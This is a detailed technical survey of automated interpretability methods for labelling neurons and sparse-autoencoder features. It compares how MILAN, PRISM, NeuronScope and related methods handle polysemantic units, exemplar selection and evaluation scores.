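In a made-up example, people describe a set of orange things as "colourful things" with probability 0.10 and as "orange-coloured things" with probability 0.06. Across all units, they use the first phrase 5% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time. "Colourful things" has the higher p(d | E), but "orange-coloured things" has the higher PMI, because 0.06/0.002 is 30 while 0.10/0.05 is only 2.

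PMI is closely linked to the size principle. By Bayes' rule, p(d | E)/p(d) equals p(E | d)/p(E), and p(E) is the same for every description, so the description with the highest PMI is the one that makes the exemplars most probable, whatever its prior. Like the size principle, PMI needs an added penalty to rule out a description that only lists the exemplars.

Hernandez and colleagues don't use PMI in this pure form. It produced clumsy sentences, because the penalty also falls on common words such as "the". They multiply log p(d) by 0.2 and apply the score only to 50 candidates that already have a high p(d | E). The weighted score can be rewritten as

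$$\log p(E\mid d)+0.8\,\log p(d)-\log p(E)$$

so most of the prior comes back. In the made-up example, the lead of "orange-coloured things" shrinks from 15 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1.

The prior also lowers the score of labels that join two concepts, because people seldom write them. If people used "orange-coloured or a sign" a hundredth as often as "orange-coloured", the penalty would be about 40 to 1. In the earlier calculation with three orange things and one sign, the joined label led by only 12 to 1, so it would lose to "orange-coloured". This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it on MILAN.

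Both of MILAN's probabilities come from models that Hernandez and colleagues trained on human descriptions of 20,000 units from seven vision networks. Three people looked at each unit's exemplars and described what was "common to the image regions". MILAN therefore learned from people who were looking for a common theme, although it has no prompt itself.

The penalty on generic text seems to help a little. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's labels with human ones on four networks held out of training, using BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. PMI scored between 0.01 and 0.08 higher than p(d | E) alone on every network. However, Bai and colleagues found that the human descriptions are a poor standard. They took 103 units for which at least two of the three human descriptions roughly agreed, and labelled every unit "depictions". On average, this label matched the human descriptions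 better than the labels from MILAN or from their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, so a good match with the human descriptions is weak evidence that a label is specific enough.

MILAN's labels also did badly in a more practical test. Bai and colleagues took classes of pictures from other datasets, found the unit whose label was closest to each class name, and measured how well the unit's activation distinguished that class from the others. Depending on the dataset, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.65 with MILAN's labels and 0.70 to 0.74 with Describe-and-Dissect's. They suspect that MILAN's labels are too generic to single out the right unit. Describe-and-Dissect captions the images first, while MILAN writes labels directly from them. But the result is only weak evidence for captioning, because Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN's describer from scratch on a fairly small dataset, whereas Describe-and-Dissect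 uses large pretrained models.

### Asking a language model for one sentence

In OpenAI's 2023 method, GPT-4 reads text excerpts in which each token comes with its activation, scaled from 0 to 10, and writes one explanation. The method needs no model of how people describe units. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to LLaVA 1.5, a model that reads both pictures and text. Its explainer, GPT-4o, sees five samples for each neuron. Each sample is a picture with its accompanying text, and the patches that activated the neuron more look more transparent.

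The prompt given to GPT-4o says that each neuron "looks for some particular thing" and asks the model to "summarize in a single sentence what the neuron is looking for", without listing examples of words. The prompt for Describe-and-Dissect asks for "one coherent and concise concept label". Both prompts presuppose that the unit has one concept. Neither forbids a label that joins two concepts, and GPT-4o described one LLaVA neuron as responding to things related to airplanes and airports. But neither asks the explainer to check whether the examples fall into more than one group.

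Xu and colleagues tested their labels on 800 neurons of each kind. The average simulation score was 0.16 for neurons that respond to pictures, 0.24 for those that respond to text and 0.235 for those that respond to both. These correlations are weak, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the labels. For pictures, the simulator marks each region as either 1 or 0, so it could not reproduce graded activations even from a perfect label.

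### Documented failures of single labels

Researchers have published examples of single labels that went wrong, but not counts of how often this happens. The table lists some of the clearest examples. The first row comes from Bai and colleagues, the last from Xu and colleagues, and the rest from Hernandez and colleagues.

| Unit | What people saw in the exemplars | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
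| ResNet-50, layer 3, neuron 193 | Several unrelated things, or nothing clear | "patterned items" |
| BigGAN, layer 1, unit 486 | Sea life | "similar color patterns" |
| AlexNet, layer 5, unit 239 | Yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects | "noodle dishes" |
| DINO, layer 8, unit 72 | The crowd | "athletes" |
| A visual neuron in LLaVA 1.5 | Lamps | "indoor settings or rooms" |

According to Bai and colleagues, their method gives vague labels like "patterned items" when a neuron is polysemantic or has no clear interpretation. But a vague label doesn't prove that a unit is mixed. The people who looked at the BigGAN unit agreed well enough to call it sea life, and Hernandez and colleagues attribute its vague label to a concept missing from MILAN's training data.

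Generating several candidate labels and choosing among them can reduce this vagueness, as long as one of the candidates is better. Describe-and-Dissect's first candidate for one ResNet-50 neuron was "Visual Elements", but its selection step chose "colorful festive settings" instead.

A single label sometimes describes only one part of what the examples show. The label "noodle dishes" leaves out the animals and brass instruments among that AlexNet unit's exemplars. Similarly, MILAN's label for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Bai and colleagues report the same kind of error for neuron 106 in layer 3 of ResNet-50, where their method picked out one element of the images because the real concept was less obvious.

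An omission like this matters most when people search the labels. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether networks trained on photographs with blurred faces still had units that respond to faces. They searched the labels for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", inspected the matches by hand, and found 142 face units, compared with 213 in the same kinds of network trained on unblurred photographs. The networks had therefore learned to detect faces despite the blurring. But the search could miss a unit that responded to both faces and clocks if its label mentioned only clocks, and the results don't show how many such units there are.

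An incomplete label may be good enough for other purposes. Hernandez and colleagues also trained a network on photographs with words written in the corner, so that it learned to rely on the words. MILAN's labels identified 300 units related to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on test images with misleading words. The labels only had to mention text for those 13 units to be found, even if they left out other things the units responded to.

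A summary can describe a background that the examples share instead of what activates the neuron. The LLaVA neuron responds to lamps, but all five of its pictures showed indoor scenes. GPT-4o labelled it "things related to indoor settings or rooms" from the plain pictures, and "things related to lamps" when transparency showed which patches had activated the neuron. Xu and colleagues give one other example where marking the patches improved the label, but they don't report how much it changes the scores overall.

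Marking the active region doesn't always work. The masks on the DINO unit's exemplars marked the crowd, but MILAN still described the athletes nearby. Unlike the omission of the cupcakes, this error has little to do with summarising. Captions written separately for five unmarked pictures would probably all mention the room as well, so describing each exemplar separately doesn't protect against a shared background.

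A label may name a theme that the unit doesn't respond to. Bai and colleagues labelled a network that classifies satellite images, using a collection that also included ordinary photographs. About 42% of the neurons in its fourth layer got the label "fishing". Removing all of them didn't change the accuracy on any of the ten classes, and Bai and colleagues conclude that these neurons are irrelevant to the task. It's also possible that many of them hardly activate on anything, in which case their top images would be close to arbitrary. Either way, the labelling prompt gave GPT-3.5 no way to answer that the captions had nothing important in common.

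### Labels that join concepts with "and" or "or"

A single label can name two concepts, like "Socrates, or Los Angeles". Bai and colleagues note that their labels often use conjunctions this way, and their published examples include "oceanic and celestial scenes" and "animal and human portraits". These examples don't show how often an explainer mentions both concepts when it should, and that frequency remains unknown.

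The word "and" can also make a label ambiguous, since "dog faces and cupcakes" could mean pictures of either one or pictures that contain both. An image generator given this label might well draw a dog next to a cupcake every time. A unit that responded only to dog faces would activate on all of those pictures, so the check would not reveal that the label was wrong to include cupcakes. "Dog faces or cupcakes" is clearer, and generating the two kinds of picture separately is safer still.

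One comparison seems to count against joined labels, though I would not put much weight on it. An older method called Compositional Explanations describes a unit with a logical formula with up to two connectives. In tests by Hernandez and colleagues, it scored 0.01 to 0.03 for similarity to human descriptions, while Network Dissection, which gives each unit a one-word label, scored 0.21 to 0.25. They say that the complex formulas made the labels less precise. But they also say that Compositional Explanations had a smaller vocabulary, and a formula is likely to look unlike a human description even when it is correct.

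*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) allows a second concept in the answer. The method classifies inputs using a small selection of SAE features, for example 34 out of 8,192 on a dataset with ten classes, so a slow labelling procedure for each one is practical. A vision-language model, acting as an agent, looks at the top exemplars, generates or edits pictures, and measures how strongly they activate the feature, for up to 25 rounds. It then gives a description, a label, an optional second label and a confidence rating. Its instructions list "conflicting concepts in the top exemplars" as a factor that should affect the rating.

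This design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it works better. Stammer and colleagues say that verifying the agent's labels "remains open", so it is unclear whether the agent uses the second label when it should. The prompt also still refers to "the visual concept that maximally activates" the feature, in the singular.

Bai and colleagues produce several labels differently, by keeping the best of the five candidates and adding other high-scoring ones, dropping any that are too similar in meaning. For one ResNet-50 neuron, this gave labels for polka dots and for metal textures. But all five candidates are generated from the same request for what most of the captions share, so they may all omit a concept that appears in only two or three exemplars.

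Joined labels can help researchers find mixed units. Hernandez and colleagues measured the largest distance in meaning between any two words of a label, and treated a large distance as a sign that the unit detects dissimilar things. Deleting such units from a ResNet-18 network hurt its accuracy less than deleting random units. But the measure works only if the label names both things. If the label for the dog-and-cupcake unit mentions only dogs, the unit looks like any other dog detector.

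### When a mixed set has a shared property

Sometimes the exemplars look unrelated but share a feature that the method misses. Bai and colleagues think that neuron 515 in layer 3 of ResNet-50 responds to animal ears, but their method missed the ears and produced a more general label that wrongly mentioned resting. Neuron 1880 in layer 4 probably responds to patterns of lines, which the method didn't pick out from the things they were part of, such as plants.

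The AlexNet unit in the table may be another case. Animals, food and instruments have little in common, but the human description also includes the colours yellow and green. If the unit responds to those colours, "animals, food or instruments" would be a bad label even though it fits every exemplar. It would lead readers to expect a response to a grey elephant and none to a yellow-green curtain. Joining concepts with "or" can therefore obscure a simple explanation, while using a single broad term can merge two separate ones.

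Even the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes is not clearly polysemantic. Hernandez and colleagues call these "perceptually similar but fundamentally different objects", which suggests that the unit may respond to a visual pattern they share. Xu and colleagues raise a related difficulty with airplanes and airports, which could count as two concepts or as one, aviation. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends partly on which concepts people already have words for.

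New inputs can often show which label is right when the exemplars fit both. If pictures with the same shapes and markings but no dog or cupcake activate the unit, the shared pattern is the better explanation. If only dogs and cupcakes activate it, the label needs both. The agent in ANYBOTTLE has instructions to run such tests, for example by recolouring an exemplar, changing its texture while keeping its outline, or cropping it to one part, and then checking whether the unit still activates. Stammer and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive for a full set of SAE features, so they label only the features their method selects.

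## Which examples are shown, and how many

An explainer can only describe concepts that appear in the exemplars. If a unit responds to orange things and to signs but the exemplars show only orange things, "orange-coloured" is the best label anyone could write from them, and describing each exemplar separately would miss the signs too. So some of the loss that people might blame on summarising happens earlier, when researchers decide how many exemplars to collect, how strongly each must activate the unit, and which dataset to take them from.

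### The number of examples

The number of examples varies a lot between studies. Wu and colleagues captioned five clips per neuron, OpenAI used 20 excerpts, and Mondal and colleagues counted topics in 435 reviews. Paulo and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether the number matters. They showed their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 10, 20, 40 or 60 activating passages for each SAE feature. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 passages, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. The median detection score was 0.71 with 10, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. Random labels scored 0.51 on both.

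These gains are small compared with the differences between features. With 40 passages, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86. A stronger explainer didn't help much either. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median fuzzing score of 0.75, and so did labels that people wrote for 100 features. Both models date from 2024, and a current model might benefit more from 60 passages.

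A median score is also weak evidence of whether extra examples reveal a second concept. The made-up collection of orange things and signs gives some idea of their effect. With the sizes and noise rate used there, "orange-coloured or a sign" beats "orange-coloured" once signs make up about 15% of the exemplar set, whether the set has ten exemplars or a thousand. Extra exemplars only bring the share of signs in the set closer to their true share.

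Suppose the exemplars are a random sample of the inputs that activate the unit, and 20% of those inputs are signs. The chance that a set contains too few signs for an ideal summariser to choose the either-or label is 38% with 10 exemplars and 16% with 40. But if only 10% of the inputs are signs, the chance is 74% with 10 exemplars and 79% with 40, so the larger set makes the summariser slightly more likely to treat the signs as noise.

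Separate descriptions have no such threshold. If 10% of the examples are signs, the chance that at least one exemplar is a sign rises from 65% in a set of 10 to 99% in a set of 40. A reader of all 40 descriptions could notice it, and would then have to decide whether it was a stray. A larger exemplar set may therefore help separate descriptions more than a joint summary. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Paulo and colleagues tested only joint summaries, so their scores can't confirm it. Their prompt also told the explainer that it need not mention uninformative examples and must not list possible interpretations, which probably makes it easier to leave out a minority of examples.

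The length of each example also limits what the label can capture. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens, and they expect their method to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. Longer passages would have meant showing fewer of them or paying for a more powerful explainer.

### Strong and weak activations

Many labelling methods show the explainer only the passages that activate a unit most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with two ways of covering the whole range of activations. They either picked activating passages at random, or ranked them by activation, divided the ranking into equal parts and took the same number from each.

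The table gives the median scores. The embedding score is a kind of AUC. A small text model measures how similar each passage is to the label, and the score is the chance that an activating passage is more similar to it than a non-activating one.

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
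| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Showing the explainer examples from across the activation range, instead of only the strongest, raises fuzzing and detection scores by 0.02 to 0.04 but lowers embedding scores. The test favoured the wider samples because its activating passages came in equal numbers from each tenth of the range. A label written from the strongest passages therefore had to predict many passages weaker than any the explainer had seen.

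The wider samples also lowered specificity. Labels written from the strongest passages were better for ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but worse for recognising text that does, especially when the activation was weak. The test used 100 passages of each kind, so the overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds and doesn't show this trade-off.

The choice of passages can change a feature's label substantially. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, in settings such as chemistry and data processing. Passages from the whole range led to a label that included buffer zones but also "buff" and "Buffy", from the television series. The wider label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. The narrower label was a fair summary of its passages, but they didn't mention Buffy, so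 rewording the prompt would not have fixed the omission. It is unclear whether the feature is polysemantic, because it may simply respond to the letters "buff".

For the other feature, by contrast, the strongest passages produced the better label. They were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the label written from them scored 0.89 on detection. When the explainer was given passages from the whole activation range, it missed the food and described words that come before or after prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity. That label scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

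A wider sample can reveal a missing concept, but it is harder for the explainer to summarise, and the result may be too vague to use. People have similar trouble. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) cites earlier work by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that people could often make sense of a neuron's very highest activations, but that this quickly became difficult over more of the range. PRISM compromises by sampling from the top one per cent.

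### A separate label for each range

Another option is to separate strong and weak activations and label each group. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did this for image networks in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They built on Mu and Andreas's Compositional Explanations, which used only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations.

La Rosa and colleagues pool all the non-zero values in a channel's activation grids and sort them into five groups with k-means clustering. Because the values are single numbers, each group is an interval of activation values. The grouping does not use any information about what the pictures show.

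For each interval, the method marks the positions in every picture where the activation falls inside it. It then searches for a formula of three concepts, joined by "or", "and" or "and not", whose regions in a hand-annotated dataset best match the marked positions. The match is the intersection over union (IoU). If M(x) is the set of marked positions in picture x, and S(x, L) is the set of positions that fit the formula L, then

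$$\mathrm{IoU}(L)=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap S(x,L)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup S(x,L)|}$$

An IoU of 1 would mean that the formula picks out exactly the marked positions, and 0 that it picks out none of them.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels for all five activation ranges were related, and about 85% were polysemantic by this standard. Mu and Andreas had reported a figure of 31% for the highest activations alone. One polysemantic unit, neuron 368, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths.

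La Rosa and colleagues had no fixed rule for deciding which labels were related, and they say that their judgement was subjective and the numbers only an indication. They did treat different labels as related in cases of what they call progressive specialisation. Neuron 455, for example, responded to streets at every activation strength, but in more specific contexts as the activation rose. A summary that said "streets" would be incomplete, but it would not hide an unrelated concept.

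The gap between 31% and 85% probably overstates how much is missed by looking only at the top range. Five formulas of three concepts each contain up to 15 concepts, and 15 concepts are less likely to all be related than three. Different people also judged the two sets of labels. The labels fit loosely, with an average IoU of 0.09 in the highest range, so some of the unrelated concepts may be poor descriptions of what the unit responds to.

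The lowest activation range got a label such as "black or blue or grey" in 93% of units, and the second-lowest range did in 37%. La Rosa and colleagues found such labels in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks, so they treat them as defaults that the search returns when activations are effectively random. If some of these defaults were counted as unrelated concepts, they would have raised the 85%. Defaults almost never appeared in the top three ranges, so a method that covers the middle and upper ranges could avoid most of this noise.

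In networks whose activations go below zero, an exemplar set made up of the highest activations also leaves out the strongly negative ones. In a layer of DenseNet161 without a ReLU step, 95% of units had a default label in the middle range, around zero, but only 5% had one in the lowest range, which held the most negative values. Strongly negative activations therefore usually got a label of their own.

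### How much the top examples account for

Lower activations might not matter if they had little effect on what a network does. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50 by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how the network's results changed on the ImageNet validation images. The impact of neuron k on an image is

$$I_k=\frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k-\Delta L_k}{2}$$

where ΔAcc is the neuron's contribution to accuracy on that image, as a share of the network's total accuracy, and ΔL is its contribution to the loss (the training measure of error), as a share of the total loss. A positive value means that the neuron improves the prediction.

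Top impact is the share of a neuron's total impact that comes from the images that activate it most. If the images in dataset D are in order from the highest activation to the lowest, and β is the fraction of them that somebody looks at, then

$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x\in D}|I_k(x)|}$$

The bars mean that harmful effects count as much as helpful ones. If every image mattered equally for a neuron, its top impact would equal β, so the top 10% of images would account for 10% of its impact. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50.

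| Images included, from the highest activation down | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top half | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN labels a unit from 15 images. Each matters between eight and nine times as much as an average image, but there are so few of them that together they account for only about 0.25% of the unit's impact.

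A neuron's label can still cover part of the other 99.7% of its impact. If a neuron responds to dogs, the top 15 images might all be dogs, and so might thousands of images further down. The label "dogs" would then cover a much larger share of the impact than the 15 images do. Adding up absolute values also counts a large number of tiny changes, many of which may follow no describable pattern. Top impact measures how much of a neuron's effect the explainer hasn't looked at, not whether that part contains other concepts.

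Oikarinen and Weng argue that inputs with lower activations are often very different from the top ones, which don't reliably predict them. La Rosa and colleagues found some evidence in another network that lower activations matter too. When they masked one activation range at a time, the network changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of its predictions, with the smallest effect from the lowest range. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so the highest activations have an outsized effect for their number.

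Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as

$$s(x)=w_1\,P(\text{dog}\mid x)+w_2\,P(\text{pet}\mid x)$$

where s(x) is the predicted activation on image x and each P is the probability that the concept is in the image. The method fits the weights to images from the whole activation range. It adds concepts one by one, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough. Unlike a prompt that asks for one theme, this procedure has no preference for concepts that belong together, so "dog" and "cupcake" could both get a weight. Minority concepts can still fall out, because a concept that appears in very few images improves the overall prediction very little.

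The weighted descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier labels on one version of the simulation test. This difference combines the effects of a wider range, several concepts and numerical weights, so it doesn't measure what the range alone contributes.

### Where the examples come from

A dataset can make a mixed unit look simple even when the number and range of exemplars are reasonable. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that a BERT neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex.

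The sentences that most activate a neuron can share a clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. Someone who used only the first dataset would have good reason to think the neuron was easy to label.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for directions in BERT's activation space, which are linear combinations of neurons. They attribute it partly to the geometry of that space and partly to the narrow range of English in common text datasets. As a simplified picture, suppose the sentences of one dataset form a cloud in the space, with similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction will often sit in the same corner of the cloud, so they will resemble one another. Another dataset forms a different cloud, so its top ten sentences along the same direction will have something else in common.

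Describing each exemplar separately does not solve this problem. If all ten sentences share a pattern, ten separate descriptions will probably agree, and a measure based on their agreement would count the neuron as monosemantic. Researchers have to compare exemplar sets from different sources, or draw one set from a mixture. A mixture may not be enough if the explainer is given only the highest-activating examples, since they may all come from one source.

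BERT is an old model, and later work has not settled how far the illusion extends to SAE features. Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored about the same whether the passages came from RedPajama-v2 or the Pile, two broad text collections, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. But similar scores don't show that a feature gets the same *label* from both collections. BERT's neurons could also look clear within a single dataset, and the problem appeared only in a comparison between datasets.

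The choice of dataset had a larger effect on which features had any exemplars. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 through Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. A concept that is missing from the dataset can't appear in any label. If a feature responds to two concepts and one is missing from the dataset, the exemplars will give no sign of the missing one.

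Recent studies still often rely on top activations or a single source. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) based the labels they wrote themselves on the passages in the Pile with the highest activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained their language-model SAEs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They set aside about 500,000 tokens of other articles for writing labels and another 500,000 for testing them. Keeping the two sets apart would expose a label that depended on the peculiarities of a few articles. But a label that holds only for encyclopedic prose could still pass the test, because all the articles come from Wikipedia.

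## Grouping examples by meaning before labelling

An explainer can drop a minority concept when it receives exemplars of the minority and majority concepts together. Sorting the exemplars by meaning first avoids this. If a unit responds to both orange things and signs, the orange things go into one group and the signs into another, and the explainer labels each group separately. But nobody knows beforehand how many concepts a unit responds to or which exemplars belong to which concept, so an algorithm has to infer the groups. Wrong groupings can hide a concept or make one look like several.

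### From 1,000 excerpts to five labels

PRISM labels five groups of excerpts per unit. It takes them from C4, a large collection of web pages, which it splits into 512-token excerpts. To choose 1,000 excerpts, it divides the top one per cent of mean activations into 1,000 equal steps and takes one excerpt from each, so the set isn't limited to the excerpts with the very strongest activations.

If e(x) is the embedding of excerpt x, the vector that represents its meaning, k-means looks for the five groups that make this sum as small as possible:

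$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert e(x)-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here C_j is a group and μ_j is the average of its vectors, so each excerpt should end up close to its group's centre.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, writes the explanations. In the 20 strongest excerpts of each group, square brackets mark the top 10% of tokens by activation within each excerpt, which can be about 50 tokens out of 512. Gemini's instructions are to identify the common pattern and look for "overarching concepts" instead of listing the marked words.

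Each of the five labels is therefore a joint summary and can fail in the same ways as a single label for the whole unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reproduces a label for GPT-2 XL that reads "Textile material, food and beverage, medicinal substances". Another lists the health benefits of avocado, colour testing tools, teriyaki chicken wings and the identification of blood parasites in reptiles, among other things. Sorting the excerpts into five groups evidently doesn't guarantee that each group has one theme.

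The polysemanticity score measures how similar the five labels are. If τ_i is the embedding of label i, the score is the average cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\tau_i,\tau_j)$$

Despite the name, a *low* score means that the unit looks polysemantic.

Averaging the similarities between a unit's labels loses some detail. Suppose two labels for the same concept have a similarity of 0.9 and two labels for unrelated concepts have a similarity of 0.2. If four labels agree and the fifth is about something else, the average over the ten pairs is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2)/10, or 0.62. Five loosely related labels with a similarity of 0.62 for every pair get the same score. A reader has to look at the labels to tell the two kinds of unit apart, so the list of labels is more useful than the score.

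The main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's labels for it include one about quantities, numbers and time periods and another about indefinite articles. A further group of examples concerns opinions. The PRISM team treat the neuron as having several distinct concepts that a single label would miss.

That may be right, but numbers and indefinite articles both often come before a noun and indicate quantity, as in "two weeks" and "a week". If the neuron responds to words in that position, two of its labels describe one grammatical pattern, and OpenAI's description was more accurate than it looks. Opinions are harder to explain this way. Passages with numbers that don't count anything, such as telephone numbers, would help to test this explanation.

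People's judgements of polysemanticity broadly agreed with the PRISM score. Seven participants labelled the groups of examples for eight units and rated how consistent each unit's labels were, from 0 to 1. For one GPT-2 XL neuron the human rating was 0.40 and the PRISM score 0.38, and units with high scores also got higher ratings. Because the participants worked from groups that k-means had already formed, their agreement supports the step from groups to score but can't show whether k-means had split one concept or merged two.

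### How much of the gain comes from grouping

The PRISM team tested each label by having Gemini write ten passages that fit it, then comparing the unit's activations on those passages with those on 1,000 control texts. They did this for about 60 units in each of four networks. The table gives the average AUC published in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* for PRISM and for whichever competing method scored highest. All the competing methods give one label per unit.

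| Units | Best competing single label | Mean of PRISM's five | Best of PRISM's five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scores far higher than the single label from OpenAI's 2023 method. The lead is smaller on Llama and disappears on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2's SAE features, the best of the five scores lower than the single label. The mean of the five beats the single label only on GPT-2 XL, and only by 0.01.

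Taking the best of five scores gives PRISM five chances to do well, while the other methods get one. Luck affects each score because ten passages are a small sample. If a label had nothing to do with the unit and its ten passages were independent, its AUC would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best AUC from five such labels would average about 0.61. Passages written for the same label are not really independent, so the effect of luck is probably larger.

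The PRISM team ran two checks on GPT-2 XL that show roughly how much picking the best of five labels raises the score. In one, they replaced the strongly activating excerpts with random sentences, grouped these at random, and had the explainer label the groups as usual. The labels averaged 0.54, but the best of five scored 0.68. In the other, they gave each neuron labels written for other neurons, and the best of five scored 0.65, which is still higher than the single label's 0.64.

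The real labels still scored much higher than this, at 0.85, so they do contain information about the neurons. But neither check shows that the grouping supplied that information. Random sentences differ from PRISM's excerpts both in how strongly they activate the neuron and in how they are grouped. A more informative check would shuffle the same strong excerpts among the five groups.

The most useful evidence comes from varying the number of groups, k. When k = 1, the excerpts are not grouped, and the explainer writes a single label from the strongest of the 1,000 excerpts.

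| Number of groups | Best label | Mean of all labels |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

PRISM's single label scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's. So about half of the difference between 0.64 and 0.85 was present without any grouping, probably because PRISM used a newer explainer and chose excerpts differently. The single label also scored higher than the average label from any larger number of groups.

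More groups raise the best score, but so would more attempts at the same task. If the scores of a unit's labels are normally distributed with the means in the table and a standard deviation of 0.17, the expected best score is 0.83 with three labels, 0.85 with five and 0.87 with ten, all within 0.01 of the measured values. Part of that spread must come from some labels being better than others, so the improvement isn't entirely due to chance, but a fair comparison would also have the explainer write five labels for the ungrouped excerpts and keep the best one.

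The PRISM team attribute the falling mean to coherent patterns being split across groups. But grouping could also lower the mean by bringing in weaker excerpts, because the explainer receives the top 20 from every group instead of the top 20 overall. This effect may be minor, since labels written from the top quarter of activations scored the same on average as labels written from the top one per cent.

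The published version includes another single-label baseline, MaxAct, which uses PRISM's prompt but only the five strongest excerpts from a sample of 10,000. It scored 0.54 on Llama, slightly above the mean of PRISM's five descriptions, and 0.60 on Gemma 2, above the best of the five. MaxAct used a different explainer, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, so this isn't a clean comparison either. The table's MaxAct entry for GPT-2 XL is best ignored because it is identical to the one for GPT-2 Small. It includes a percentage, 11.86%, that equals 7 out of the 59 features tested in GPT-2 Small but isn't possible with the 60 neurons tested in GPT-2 XL.

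The size of PRISM's lead also depends on which model generates the test passages. The next table shows the GPT-2 XL scores on passages from four models.

| Model that wrote the passages | OpenAI's single label | Mean of PRISM's five | Best of PRISM's five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

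The PRISM team say that the ranking of the methods stays the same, which is true of the best of five labels, but the mean of five falls slightly below the single label with every writer except Gemini. Gemini also wrote PRISM's labels, so it may be better at turning them into passages like those it saw when writing them. With Qwen3, the best of five leads by only 0.04, which could easily come from picking the luckiest of five labels.

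The AUC test scores each label separately, so none of these figures measures how well the five labels together cover the unit. Grouping may reveal a second concept that a single label would omit and still not improve any of these scores. The main evidence that PRISM can find mixed units is therefore its examples, and its high best-of-five scores are weak evidence for grouping.

### Grouping descriptions instead of exemplars

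*NeuronScope*, from January 2026, leaves the exemplars together and splits up the explanation. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the strongly activating excerpts and writes broad hypotheses about the neuron, keeping every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits the hypotheses into single conditions, each a sentence of the form "This neuron activates when ...".
3. An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups those with similar meanings. The condition closest to the centre of each group represents it.
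4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative condition in up to five rounds. Each round produces eight candidates, and the one with the best simulation score wins.

The prompts in the first two steps have an advantage over a request for one brief label because GPT-4o doesn't have to choose one of several possible concepts, and a sentence that joins two concepts is split instead of shortened. But the exemplars are used only to write the hypotheses and to score the finished conditions, so if the hypotheses don't mention signs, there will be no condition about signs to group.

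The reported gains come from the fourth step, rewriting the labels. This raised the average simulation score by about 0.05 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52 depending on the layer, by 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma 2 2B, and by about 0.10 in Qwen3 4B. The "single-pass" baseline is NeuronScope without the rewriting. Both versions use the same groups, so the scores show that feedback from activations improves a label's wording. They don't show whether several labels are better than one.

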